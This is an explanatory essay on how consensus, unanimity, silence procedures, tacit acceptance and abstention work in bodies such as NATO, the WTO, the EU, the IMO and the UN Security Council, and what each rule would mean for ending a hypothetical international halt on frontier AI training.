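# Consensus and unanimity in multilateral decisions, and what the difference means for ending a halt on frontier AI training

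## What is consensus, and how does it differ from unanimity?

Consensus and unanimity are two rules by which groups of states make decisions together. If governments agreed to ban the training of AI systems above a stated scale (an "AI halt"), how they could later agree to end the ban or raise the limit would depend heavily on which rule they had chosen. No such halt exists, only published drafts of one.

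Under both consensus and unanimity, one determined state can stop a decision, which is probably why people often use the words interchangeably. The rules differ in what a state has to do for a decision to pass. Strict unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, so a state that does nothing blocks the decision. A milder form requires only that nobody vote against, so states may abstain without blocking the proposal. Under consensus there is no vote. The chair puts a text to the meeting and treats it as adopted if no state formally objects, so a state that dislikes the text but stays silent lets it pass. Some bodies do this in writing, with a deadline, which diplomats call a silence procedure.

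InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as a spoken or written statement by which a delegation informs the meeting that it objects to the adoption of a proposal. A delegate can criticise a text at length and ask for the criticism to go on the record without formally objecting. In practice, according to InforMEA, the chair asks whether there is consensus, hears no objection, and announces "It is so decided."

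### Definitions in treaty texts

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection" (Article 161(8)(e)). The definition applies only to the 36-member Council of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining of the deep seabed. Under the 1982 text, the Council needed consensus for only a few questions, such as the mining regulations and amendments to the part of the convention that covers the deep seabed. Other questions of substance needed a majority of two thirds or three quarters.

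The same paragraph sets a timetable for handling objections. The Council's President has 14 days after a proposal is submitted to determine whether anyone would object. If someone would, the President has three days to convene a conciliation committee of at most nine members, which has another 14 days to look for a version that nobody will oppose. If the committee finds none, it reports the grounds of the opposition, and the paragraph doesn't provide for a vote after that.

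Trade negotiators added a condition about attendance. Under a footnote to Article IX:1 of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a body has decided by consensus if "no Member, present at the meeting when the decision is taken, formally objects". A government that wants to block a decision must therefore have a representative at the meeting. Article IX:1 also provides for a vote when members cannot reach consensus. Each member has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast normally decides. Members have hardly ever used this provision. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) cites a 2002 article that found no voting at the WTO at all.

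Article X of the same agreement requires strict unanimity to amend Article IX. The amendment takes effect only once every member has accepted it by depositing a document with the Director-General. So WTO members can take an ordinary decision while many of them do nothing, but they cannot change how they decide unless every government acts to accept the change.

The European Union uses both rules, in two bodies with similar names. The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, sets the Union's general political directions and priorities (European Union, 2016). It decides by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise, according to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by consensus*. The Council, made up of ministers, needs unanimity only where a treaty article expressly requires it. In practice this means politically sensitive issues, according to EU Monitor's *Council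 decides by unanimity*. One example is foreign policy, where Article 31(1) of the Union's founding treaty requires both bodies to act unanimously, with exceptions (European Union, 2016).

The European Union uses a milder form of unanimity. Under Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, ministers can pass a measure that needs unanimity even if some members abstain, as long as those members are "present in person or represented". Absence does not count as an abstention, so a minister who stays away can abstain only through a colleague acting in their place.

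The effect of a leader's absence is less clear in the European Council. EU Monitor reasons that, with no formal rule, a missing leader makes consensus impossible. But in December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine, and the decision stood. Anyone drafting rules for an AI halt would do well to settle this point in writing, as the WTO's negotiators did, because a government that opposes lifting the halt might try to block the decision by staying away.

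### One without the other

Even specialists use "unanimity" in different senses. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004), a briefing for the US Congress, uses the strict sense when it explains that NATO seeks consensus rather than unanimity because unanimity would require each ally to vote in favour. In a 2007 note on working methods, the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, used a milder sense, in which a vote is unanimous if no one votes against, however many abstain.

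UN lawyers have repeatedly acknowledged that "consensus" has no authoritative interpretation. In decades of legal opinions collected by UNCITRAL, they generally take it to mean adopting a decision without formal objection and without a vote. To them, "by consensus" also implies that delegations worked together towards a text they could generally accept, while "without a vote" may mean only that nobody blocked the decision. They are firm that a binding decision binds equally whether or not states voted on it. A consensus to lift an AI halt would therefore be no weaker in law than a vote to lift it.

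Members can reach consensus while still disagreeing a good deal. UNCITRAL's report recorded a 1973 decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous, although African members had expressed reservations about one paragraph. They later told a UN trade board that there had been no consensus on that paragraph either. If consensus means the absence of objection, they were wrong, because a reservation does not prevent adoption. But they understandably did not want their lack of objection recorded as unanimous support.

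A unanimous vote may not amount to consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe a 2018 review conference on the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms. Two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition, and the United States asked for separate votes on two of those paragraphs. One state also objected to the President's request that the conference adopt the outcome "by consensus". Mozambique then called for a vote on the whole document, which passed with 98 in favour, none against and no abstentions. Ebo and Prizeman conclude that the conference had not adopted the document by consensus in the strictest sense, since states had put the contested paragraphs to a vote.

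Statistics on "consensus" need care for the same reason. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, counts a resolution as consensual only when all 15 members vote for it, so a single abstention rules it out. By that measure, its *In Hindsight* reported that 93.5 percent of resolutions were consensual from 2000 to 2013, up from 88.9 percent in the 1990s. These figures measure strict unanimity, so they aren't comparable with figures for bodies where silence is enough for consensus.

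### Rough consensus

Engineers who write technical standards use "consensus" even more loosely. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body behind many of the internet's core standards, works by "rough consensus". According to Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, the chair of a working group may go forward over a technical objection if the group has truly considered it and made an informed decision that the objection has been answered or that the problem is too small to hold up the work. Resnick writes that full consensus would be ideal, but requiring it would let one intransigent person stop everything by repeating "No!"

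Rough consensus is different from majority voting. In Resnick's account, a chair must not settle an objection merely by counting the people who disagree with it. A hundred people for and five against might not amount to rough consensus if the five have raised a problem that the others never dealt with. An objector who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) similarly defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and notes that consensus need not imply unanimity. Under this definition, an objection prevents consensus only if it persists and comes from an important interested party.

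Diplomatic consensus is in one respect easier to reach than the IETF's rough consensus. Resnick would not accept a proposal that nobody opposes but nobody much supports, or one whose critics ran out of energy, but states would let both pass. In another respect it is harder. An IETF chair may weigh the merits of an objection, while in UN practice a delegation may object on any grounds it chooses, whatever their merits. According to the legal opinions that UNCITRAL collected, a UN body cannot disregard even a single member's demand for a vote. Running an AI halt on rough consensus would ask a great deal of governments, because they would have to let a chair decide whether the others had adequately answered their worries about national security.

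### How the UN came to prefer consensus

States at first made multilateral decisions by unanimity. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) required, for most decisions, the agreement of all members represented at the meeting. The founders of the United Nations dropped this requirement for the General Assembly in 1945. Article 18 of the Charter lets the Assembly decide by a majority of members present and voting, or by two thirds on important questions. The Assembly treats members who abstain as not voting.

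UN membership grew from 51 states in 1945 to 127 by the end of 1970, largely through decolonisation, and states that had been used to winning votes began to lose them. Lockwood Payton argues that states in the voting minority generally press for consensus, however powerful they are otherwise. The majority also had a reason to accept consensus, since a resolution has little effect if the states that would have to carry it out have voted against it.

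At UNCITRAL's first session, in 1968, members agreed to decide by consensus as far as possible and to vote if that failed. Supporters argued that countries with different legal and economic systems would not adopt uniform trade rules that had passed by only a small majority. Some delegates warned against reaching consensus at all costs or merely to satisfy a dissident minority, and there was even a suggestion to drop the principle altogether. In December 1971 the General Assembly endorsed a cautious version of the principle in resolution 2837 (XXVI), which calls consensus desirable when it contributes to the "effective and lasting settlement of differences". The resolution also protects each state's right to set out its views in full.

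How often UN bodies vote varies by subject. The Assembly prepares most of its resolutions in six Main Committees, and Ebo and Prizeman describe the habits of each. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes often. At the 80th session, which opened in September 2025, it voted on 49 of the 63 draft proposals it adopted (78 percent) and held 160 further votes on separate paragraphs. The Third Committee, on social and human rights questions, votes on about a third of its texts. The Fourth Committee's practice is mixed. The Second (economic), Fifth (budget) and Sixth (legal) rarely vote. Lockwood Payton estimated that about three quarters of all Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, but that figure dates from 2010. By 2007, UNCITRAL had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a recommendation about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

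Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, and a state that loses a vote on one can carry on as before, so the First Committee's record does not show that states accept being outvoted on weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose task is to negotiate treaties, works strictly by consensus, and Ebo and Prizeman report that it has not carried out substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. A decision to lift an AI halt would change what states may lawfully do, so the Conference is a closer comparison than the First Committee.

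### Seven states and one proposal

Imagine an AI halt with seven member governments and a proposal to lift it. Three governments are in favour, one is indifferent, two are mildly opposed, and one is absent. The outcome depends on the decision rule and on whether the two opposed governments act on their opposition. The table assumes that the indifferent government abstains in any vote, and that absence counts against the proposal only under strict unanimity.

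| Rule | Both opposed states hold back | Both opposed states vote against or object |
|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity | Fails, with 3 of the 7 votes it needs | Fails |
| Unanimity with abstention allowed | Passes 3–0, with 3 abstentions | Fails 3–2 |
| Consensus (WTO wording) | Passes without a vote | Fails at the first objection |
| Rough consensus | Passes | Passes if the chair finds that the group has dealt with the objections |
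| Simple majority of votes cast | Passes 3–0 | Passes 3–2 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | Passes 3–0 | Fails, with 60 percent |

Under strict unanimity, the one government's absence is enough to defeat the proposal. Its supporters would have to get that government to attend and win over the indifferent government as well as the two opponents. The proposal in the left-hand column would also fail under the EU Council's wording, unless the absent government had asked another member to represent it.

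Consensus and the milder unanimity produce the same result in both columns. If only one of the two opponents objected or voted "no", both rules would still block the proposal, while a two-thirds vote would pass it 3–1. But in a recorded vote, each opponent has to choose between "no" and "abstain", and everyone can look up the choice. Under consensus, the chair asks once for objections, and an opponent can stay silent. The halt could then end with three of its seven members wanting it to, and the record would not show who the other four were or what they thought.

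An objection does not always block a decision, because most UN bodies that work by consensus keep the right to vote. In those bodies, an objection has the same effect as a request for a vote. If the seven states could fall back on a simple-majority vote, the two opponents could break the consensus and then lose 3–2. If their agreement allowed decisions only by consensus, the same two mild objections would keep the halt in force.

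## How does a silence procedure turn no reply into consent?

In a meeting, delegates have a few seconds to object before the chair declares consensus. A silence procedure gives their governments hours or days, so officials can study the text in their capitals. If a foreign ministry doesn't reply, its silence counts as consent, whether the ministry likes the text, dislikes it but doesn't want a fight, or never read the message.

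Silence counts as consent only because the members agreed in advance that it would. They can also agree that a text takes effect unless a third of them object, or unless all of them reject it. Governments have used all of these rules. For a halt on AI training, the choice of rule could determine whether an unanswered message ends the halt or leaves it in force.

### How NATO does it

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded the NATO military alliance, does not mention a silence procedure. According to Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking* (2003), the treaty specifies a decision rule only for inviting a new member, which requires "unanimous agreement" under Article 10. All other decisions follow custom, which NATO's website (2023) describes as consensus at every committee level, without voting. That description omits the silence procedure. The Congressional Research Service found almost no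 literature on the subject in 2004 and relied mainly on interviews with officials.

The Secretary General, NATO's International Staff or a member government can make a proposal. National delegations then discuss it in committees and working groups, with one another and with their capitals. In a 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) that updates his earlier account, Michel writes that most decision-making happens at this stage, before an issue reaches the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. In the 1980s and 1990s, senior American, British, French and German officials met informally to discuss sensitive issues among themselves first. This annoyed Italy, and the four countries began to include Italian officials case by case.

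Members use the silence procedure when they need a written decision but some delegates cannot yet give their government's position. The Secretary General, or the chair of the relevant committee, circulates a draft and sets a deadline. Any member that opposes the draft must notify the International Staff in writing before then. If no member objects, the text counts as approved, but a single objection normally sends it back to the committee for more work.

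The Secretary General cannot overrule an objection. Michel thinks an attempt to do so would probably lead other members to object in sympathy, because they would fear the precedent. NATO has no formal vote, so members cannot formally abstain. A government that dislikes a text has to object in writing or let it through.

By custom, NATO does not publicly identify a government that breaks silence. This protects objectors only partly, because governments leak, sometimes including the objector itself. Dial (2022) argues in *To Protect the Pledge* that the privacy also helps powerful members win a reluctant government's consent with favours that both can later deny, but he gives no example of such a deal.

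### Kosovo, 1999

In early 1999, NATO's 19 members debated whether to bomb the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose government was carrying out ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. They had first sought the UN Security Council's backing but did not submit a resolution after Russia signalled a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service, they decided that the consent of 19 governments would itself give the operation some political legitimacy. If any member had objected in writing, the operation would have lost that legitimacy.

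Greece was the most likely objector. Polls showed about 95 percent of the Greek public opposed intervention. The Greek government nevertheless let the key decisions pass without breaking silence, and it kept its forces out of the combat missions. It could do both because, as FOI explains, a member that joins a consensus to launch an operation has no firm obligation to take part.

Michel argues that a show of hands might have ended differently. The Greek government might have given in to pressure at home to vote against the campaign, and a Greek "no" might have made it easier for one or two other reluctant members to follow. Nobody can test this, but the Congressional Research Service also reports that Greece was uncomfortable with going to war and chose not to object because it knew what its allies wanted.

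The members had to renew their consent for each new phase of the campaign, though not for individual targets. They had divided the targets into three phases. The first covered air defences, airfields and troop concentrations, the second covered bridges and fuel depots, and the third covered sites such as police headquarters, often in cities. The Council often bypassed its committees and normally decided within 48 hours. Javier Solana, the Secretary General, used a "summary of discussions" to bring the members together without putting any one of them on the spot. The Council also authorised him to start, suspend or end the first phase himself.

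### Türkiye, 2003

Four years later the procedure failed. In late January 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the American ambassador to NATO suggested that the alliance start planning the defence of Türkiye, which borders Iraq. Belgium, France, Germany and, at first, Luxembourg withheld their agreement because they considered the planning premature and feared it would signal that NATO had accepted the "logic of war" while the Security Council was still arguing about Iraq.

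George Robertson, then Secretary General, put the decision under a silence procedure, and Belgium, France and Germany broke the silence by objecting in writing. The names of the three objectors soon became public. On 10 February Türkiye formally asked for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, which members can invoke when they believe their security is under threat. Michel places this request before the objections, while the Congressional Research Service places it after them.

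NATO removed the French objection by moving the Turkish request to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France had no seat. The other members had taken most defence matters there after France left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. The committee also worked by consensus, so Belgium and Germany could still have blocked the request, but Germany was willing to grant it and Belgium, now isolated, gave way. The committee agreed on 16 February that planning should begin, and on 19 February authorised the assistance, which included surveillance aircraft and Patriot air-defence missiles.

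The dispute angered the US Senate. In May 2003 it voted 96–0 to approve NATO's next enlargement, and in the same resolution recommended that the President put the consensus rule on the Council's agenda. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, had already defended the rule, arguing that no member, including the United States, would let the alliance decide on defence commitments without its agreement. As Michel points out, the members could change the rule only by consensus. They have kept it, but they dissolved the Defence Planning Committee in 2010, after France had rejoined the military structures, so the route that worked for Türkiye no longer exists.

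### Proposals that never reach a deadline

Two disputes from 2026 ended at an earlier stage. In May, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte gave up on a plan for each member to spend 0.25 percent of its gross domestic product a year on military aid to Ukraine. *Major NATO allies block plan to boost military aid for Ukraine* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) relays a report by *The Telegraph* that at least seven members supported the plan, while Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Spain did not. Rutte told reporters, "I don't think this one will be proposed."

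In December, Poland wanted NATO's backing for shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine before they reached the alliance's airspace. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the idea, but Germany and Italy opposed it, according to Sky TG24's *Polonia, proposta di abbattere droni russi in Ucraina divide alleati* (2026). Fakti.bg's *NATO Divided Over Response to Russian Missiles* reported that Rutte acknowledged there was "no consensus on this issue".

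None of these reports mentions a silence procedure, so both proposals probably failed during consultation, before anyone had set a deadline for objections. The press named the opponents in both cases, so the custom of not identifying who broke silence did not keep them anonymous. Counting broken silences would miss disputes like these and so understate how much NATO members disagree.

### The European Union's written procedures

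Article 12 of the EU Council's Rules of Procedure allows ministers to vote in writing on urgent matters, usually after they or their ambassadors have unanimously agreed to do so. It also provides a simpler "silence procedure" for a short list of purposes, such as replies to questions from members of the European Parliament. The list also includes the far more political purpose of carrying out the Union's foreign policy, which governments can do through COREU, an encrypted network that connects their foreign ministries.

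The country holding the Council's rotating presidency sets a deadline based on how urgent the matter is, and the text is adopted if no member objects by then. A ministry that misses the deadline has therefore accepted the text, whereas a minister's absence from a vote that requires unanimity can block adoption.

When members cannot agree on a common statement, the European Union's foreign policy chief can still issue one in his or her own name. Josep Borrell did this in February 2020, after member governments failed to agree on a response to the American peace plan for Israel and the Palestinians. Such a statement carries less weight than one from the whole Union. An AI halt could not be lifted this way, because an official's personal statement would not release any state from its obligations.

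### The General Assembly in 2020

The UN General Assembly used a silence procedure when the Covid-19 pandemic kept delegates from meeting in New York. Decision 74/544, of 27 March 2020, let the Assembly's President circulate draft decisions to all members with a deadline of at least 72 hours if he considered a plenary meeting impracticable. If no member objected by the deadline, the draft counted as adopted, and the Assembly would take note of the decision once it could meet again.

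The decision did not provide for a vote if a member objected. In a normal meeting, the Assembly can outvote an objector. The Assembly adopted the emergency rule for practical reasons, but the rule also allowed any one of the 193 members to block a text until delegates could meet.

In June 2020, Britain broke silence on the draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. The six governments objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which they thought was too close to a Chinese leadership slogan about a "community with a shared future". The General Assembly's President, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, proposed other wording, and the final text refers to "the common future of present and coming generations". The Assembly adopted the declaration in September as resolution 75/1.

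The objectors wanted the declaration but disliked one phrase, which a few weeks of redrafting could fix. An objection to ending an AI halt might be harder to resolve by redrafting if the objector thought the halt should continue.

### Taking names off a sanctions list

The Security Council administers most of its sanctions through committees on which all 15 Council members sit. The committees decide by consensus, often through a written "no-objection procedure". The chair circulates a proposal, such as adding someone to a list of people whose assets every state must freeze, and it passes if no member objects by the deadline. In the committee that deals with ISIL and Al-Qaida, members normally have ten working days. A member that needs longer can place a hold on the proposal, which leaves it pending.

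The ISIL and Al-Qaida committee once removed names in the same way, so a single member could keep a person on the list indefinitely. In 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review removal requests from people on this list. Under resolution 1989 (2011), when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions against that person end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member that disagrees with the removal can ask the chair to refer the case to the Council, and the sanctions then continue until the Council decides.

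This procedure is probably the closest precedent for lifting an AI halt, since it ends a restriction that the members themselves imposed. One objection used to be enough to keep the restriction, but now an independent finding ends it unless the members act together or one of them takes the case to the Council. The comparison is limited because the committee can relist a dangerous person it removed by mistake, whereas a developer might finish training a dangerous model before governments could restore a halt they had lifted by mistake.

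### Reports that only a consensus can reject

The World Trade Organization made a similar change to how it handles trade disputes. Before 1995, under the older trade agreement known as GATT, a panel's report took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the government that had lost could block it. Under the WTO's dispute settlement rules, the members adopt a report within 60 days unless a party to the dispute appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. This is known as negative consensus. Adoption is practically automatic, because the government that won would have to agree to reject the report.

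The new rule worked only as long as there was someone to hear appeals. WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had fewer than the three judges it needs to hear a case. A government that lost before a panel could then prevent the report from being adopted by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the appeal. Something similar could happen with an AI halt. Suppose its members agreed that the halt would end once a scientific panel declared training safe, unless they all objected. If they also had to appoint the panel by consensus, any one member could keep the halt in place by blocking every appointment.

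Michel proposed a negative consensus for NATO too, after the dispute over Türkiye. Any member that felt threatened could ask for defence planning, and the request would go ahead unless all the other members agreed to refuse it. He thought Türkiye would have got its plans quickly under this rule. Michel found no precedent for a frivolous request, though some governments might worry about provocative ones based on exaggerated threats. Members would still decide by ordinary consensus whether to carry out any plan.

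### Tacit acceptance at sea

Many rules are possible between one that lets a single government block a text and one that blocks it only if every government rejects it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used rules of this kind for about fifty years.

Amendments to early shipping treaties took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them. Acceptance came very slowly. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. Many governments had probably just not got round to accepting them.

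IMO members therefore adopted "tacit acceptance". They still have to adopt an amendment at a meeting, but it then enters into force on a fixed date unless enough parties object beforehand. Under the 1974 version of the safety treaty, an amendment is blocked if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties own at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, but the responsible committee can shorten this to one. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

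MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar rule, which the IMO still uses routinely. In IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session*, a 2025 resolution on nitrogen oxide rules for ship engines sets 1 September 2026 as the date of acceptance unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, have objected by then. Objections seem to be rare. University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records amendments that took effect in August 2005 without any objections. University of Oregon's *Amendments to the Protocol Adopting Annex VI* records one objection to a set of air pollution amendments by the July 2015 deadline.

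When 30 governments receive a text with a deadline for objections, a single objection stops it under NATO's procedure. Under MARPOL's, stopping it takes ten objections, or fewer if the objectors have large fleets. Under negative consensus, all 30 must object. If the drafters of an AI halt copied MARPOL's tonnage test, they would probably measure computing power instead of shipping, and one or two countries might then hold enough to block an amendment alone.

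Under *Article 16 amendments*, MARPOL's amendment clause, a government can also give notice, before an amendment to one of the annexes takes effect, that the amendment will bind it only after it expressly approves. This helps a government that doesn't want a new duty, but it would do little for one that wanted to keep an AI halt, because opting out of the amendment that ended the halt would not stop its rivals from resuming training.

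### The dispute over shipping emissions

In October 2025, IMO member states disputed whether tacit acceptance should apply to the Net-Zero Framework, a package of MARPOL amendments that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. Part of the money would help developing countries cut emissions from their own shipping. The IMO's environment committee had approved the draft by a vote in April. According to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, many states abstained and the United States did not attend.

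The committee met again from 14 to 17 October to adopt the package. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing the usual procedure with explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The framework's text could have stayed the same, but a government that did nothing would no longer have counted as accepting it. BIMCO thought this would have made the date of entry into force uncertain and probably much later, if the rules took effect at all. The draft contained fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring due to begin on 1 January 2028, so some requirements might have applied to a period before the rules became law.

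Supporters of tacit acceptance insisted that the IMO do what it had always done. The meeting nearly voted on the question, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. Governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the whole matter for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, which attributes the idea of that vote to the IMO's secretariat.

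The threshold for objections seems to have influenced the meeting before there was anything to object to. The Maritime Executive reports that supporters of the framework saw a risk of winning without "sufficient authority", because states with more than half the registered tonnage could later overturn the result by objecting in writing. IMO (2025) announced that members would use the year to "work towards consensus". BIMCO stressed that the meeting had never decided on explicit acceptance and so had set no precedent.

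The extra year did not settle the dispute. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that the IMO had given up the day reserved for the adjourned session before the committee met again on 30 November 2026, so there would be no vote on adoption. By then, several delegations had begun to argue that mandatory payments did not belong in this part of MARPOL. According to BIMCO's account of the 2025 meeting, the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include them if they chose.

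The committee produced a weaker text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes it as an outline that replaces the framework's two sets of emission targets with one, which would be split in two later. Shipping companies that missed the targets could invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. Tonga complained that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session". *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the start of the rules has slipped from 2027 to 2029, though the original framework is technically still under consideration.

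Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that adoption must wait until October 2027, and that governments would have to approve the weaker text in April for it to replace the original. BIMCO wants tacit acceptance for whichever version governments adopt. The IMO has not yet voted on which procedure should apply, and the states that proposed explicit acceptance in 2025 could propose it again.

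## What does a state do when it abstains or dissociates itself?

In a silence procedure, a government that does not reply has consented. Sometimes a government wants to let a text pass without appearing to support it, or without having to carry it out. It can abstain in a vote, abstain with a declaration that exempts it from the decision, stay out of the room, or join a consensus and dissociate itself from all or part of the text. The text normally passes in each case. Whether it binds that government depends on the body's rules, few of which cover absence clearly.

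### Abstention in the Security Council

In practice, when a permanent member of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) abstains, the Council still treats the resolution as adopted if enough other members vote for it. Read literally, the UN Charter seems to make such an abstention a veto. Article 27(3) requires nine votes in favour of any non-procedural decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and a country that abstains has not concurred in any ordinary sense.

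South Africa challenged this practice before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 1970 the Council had asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and two permanent members had abstained on the request. South Africa argued that the Council had therefore not validly adopted the request, so the Court could not give an opinion.

The ICJ rejected this argument in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). It started from the presumption that a resolution is valid if a properly constituted UN body passes it under its own rules and the body's president declares it passed. It then found that the Council's presidents and members, particularly the permanent members, had long and consistently treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adoption. The court reasoned that a member that abstains does not signal an objection, and that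 a permanent member can stop a resolution by voting against it. The Council continued this practice after states amended Article 27 in 1965, and UN members generally accepted it. The court relied on this practice and did not try to show that "concurring" could mean "not opposing".

The judges presumably specified "voluntary" abstention because the Charter sometimes requires members to abstain. Under Article 27(3), a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some decisions about it. South Africa argued that the Council had ignored this rule too. The judges answered that the rule applies only once the Council has determined that there is a dispute and that some of its members are parties to it. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation", and no government had asked it to treat the matter as a dispute, although South Africa had had the chance. A member deeply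 involved in a question can therefore keep its vote as long as the Council doesn't determine that the question is a dispute.

Permanent members of the Security Council have often abstained. According to Security Council Report, China abstained on 42 of the resolutions adopted in the 1990s and on 16 between 2000 and mid-December 2013. From 1990 to 2013, Russia abstained on 40, the United States on ten and the United Kingdom on none. If abstention had counted as a veto, China would have had to either support or block each of the 58 resolutions on which it abstained.

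A country that abstains in a UN Security Council vote is still bound by the result. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, with no exception for those that abstained.

### Abstention in the OECD and the EU

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has the opposite rule. Under Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), members decide by mutual agreement, but an abstention does not invalidate a decision or recommendation, which then applies to the other members "but not to the abstaining Member".

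Luxembourg and Switzerland, both with large financial centres, abstained in this way on a project against harmful tax competition. OECD (1998) recommended that members follow guidelines for dealing with tax regimes that unfairly drew business from other countries, and recorded the two abstentions in a footnote. According to the OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), the guidelines called on members to identify, report and eliminate the harmful features of their own regimes on a timetable. The OECD later noted in a progress report that the abstentions also covered the follow-up work. Decisions are binding under the convention but recommendations are not, so the two countries avoided a political commitment rather than a legal duty.

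A member that abstains can be exempted from a decision only if the decision can apply to some members and not others. The OECD's founders saw one decision that could not, the admission of a new member, and Article 16 of the OECD Convention requires unanimity for it. The members can unanimously agree to allow abstention in a particular case, but the admission then applies to everyone, including those that abstained. Lifting an AI halt could also be awkward, because under the OECD's normal rule a government that abstained would stay under the ban while the others resumed training.

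A government that abstains in the EU Council under Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union puts its disagreement on record but must still comply with the decision. Bartoloni (2023), in *Simple Abstention and Constructive Abstention in the Context of International Economic Sanctions*, compares this simple abstention to a losing vote under majority rule.

Belgium seems to have abstained in October 2022, when the EU Council adopted its eighth package of sanctions against Russia. The Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* reported that the government abstained because it feared for the country's steel industry. Prime Minister Alexander De Croo said that Belgium had let the package pass to avoid breaking European solidarity, and that a Belgian veto on these sanctions would have been unprecedented. The sanctions applied to Belgium as they did to other member states, so the abstention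 mainly helped the government explain its position at home.

### Constructive abstention

EU members can get an exemption from a foreign policy decision through constructive abstention. Under Article 31(1) of the European Union's founding treaty, a government that abstains and adds a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union. It must avoid any action likely to conflict with or impede what the Union does under the decision, and the other members must respect its position.

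The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the Union's population. With 27 members, that takes at least nine states. Germany, France and Italy together have well over a third of the population but are too few to meet the first condition, and the nine smallest members have far too few people to meet the second. Any one government can still block the decision by voting against it, so the limit matters only when none does. The limit prevents the Union from committing itself to something that a large part of its membership will not carry out.

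Governments have rarely used the procedure. Bartoloni lists three decisions up to early 2023:

| Decision | Abstained with a declaration |
|---|---|
| February 2008: a mission to Kosovo to support the police and courts | Cyprus |
| February 2022: lethal military equipment for Ukraine | Austria, Ireland and Malta |
| October 2022: a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers | Hungary |

Some counts are lower. Kiorri (2026), in *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, reports only two uses and leaves out Hungary's.

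Cyprus, one of five EU member states that did not recognise Kosovo's independence, abstained from the decision to launch the EU's mission there. The mission went ahead, but EPRS (2023), a study for the European Parliament, found that the abstention exposed the divisions between members and put further strain on the mission's resources. It suggested that the EU might have launched the mission at least as quickly by majority vote.

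The 2022 abstentions were mostly about paying for Ukraine's weapons, which the EU funded through the European Peace Facility. Under the fund's existing rules, a member that abstains from a measure supplying lethal equipment and makes a declaration does not contribute to its cost. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which reportedly faced constitutional obstacles to arming a country at war, could therefore abstain without stopping the others from funding the weapons. Bartoloni thinks such abstentions are compatible with the duty not to obstruct, because a few missing contributions do not defeat the purpose of the aid.

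Sanctions are much harder to combine with an exemption. To impose them, the EU first adopts a foreign policy decision, which requires unanimity, and then a regulation, which ministers can pass by qualified majority. A government that makes a declaration at the first step would be exempt from the decision. But if the two acts are legally separate, as the EU's Court of Justice held in a case brought by the Iranian bank Melli, the regulation would still bind that government, and it would have to apply the sanctions.

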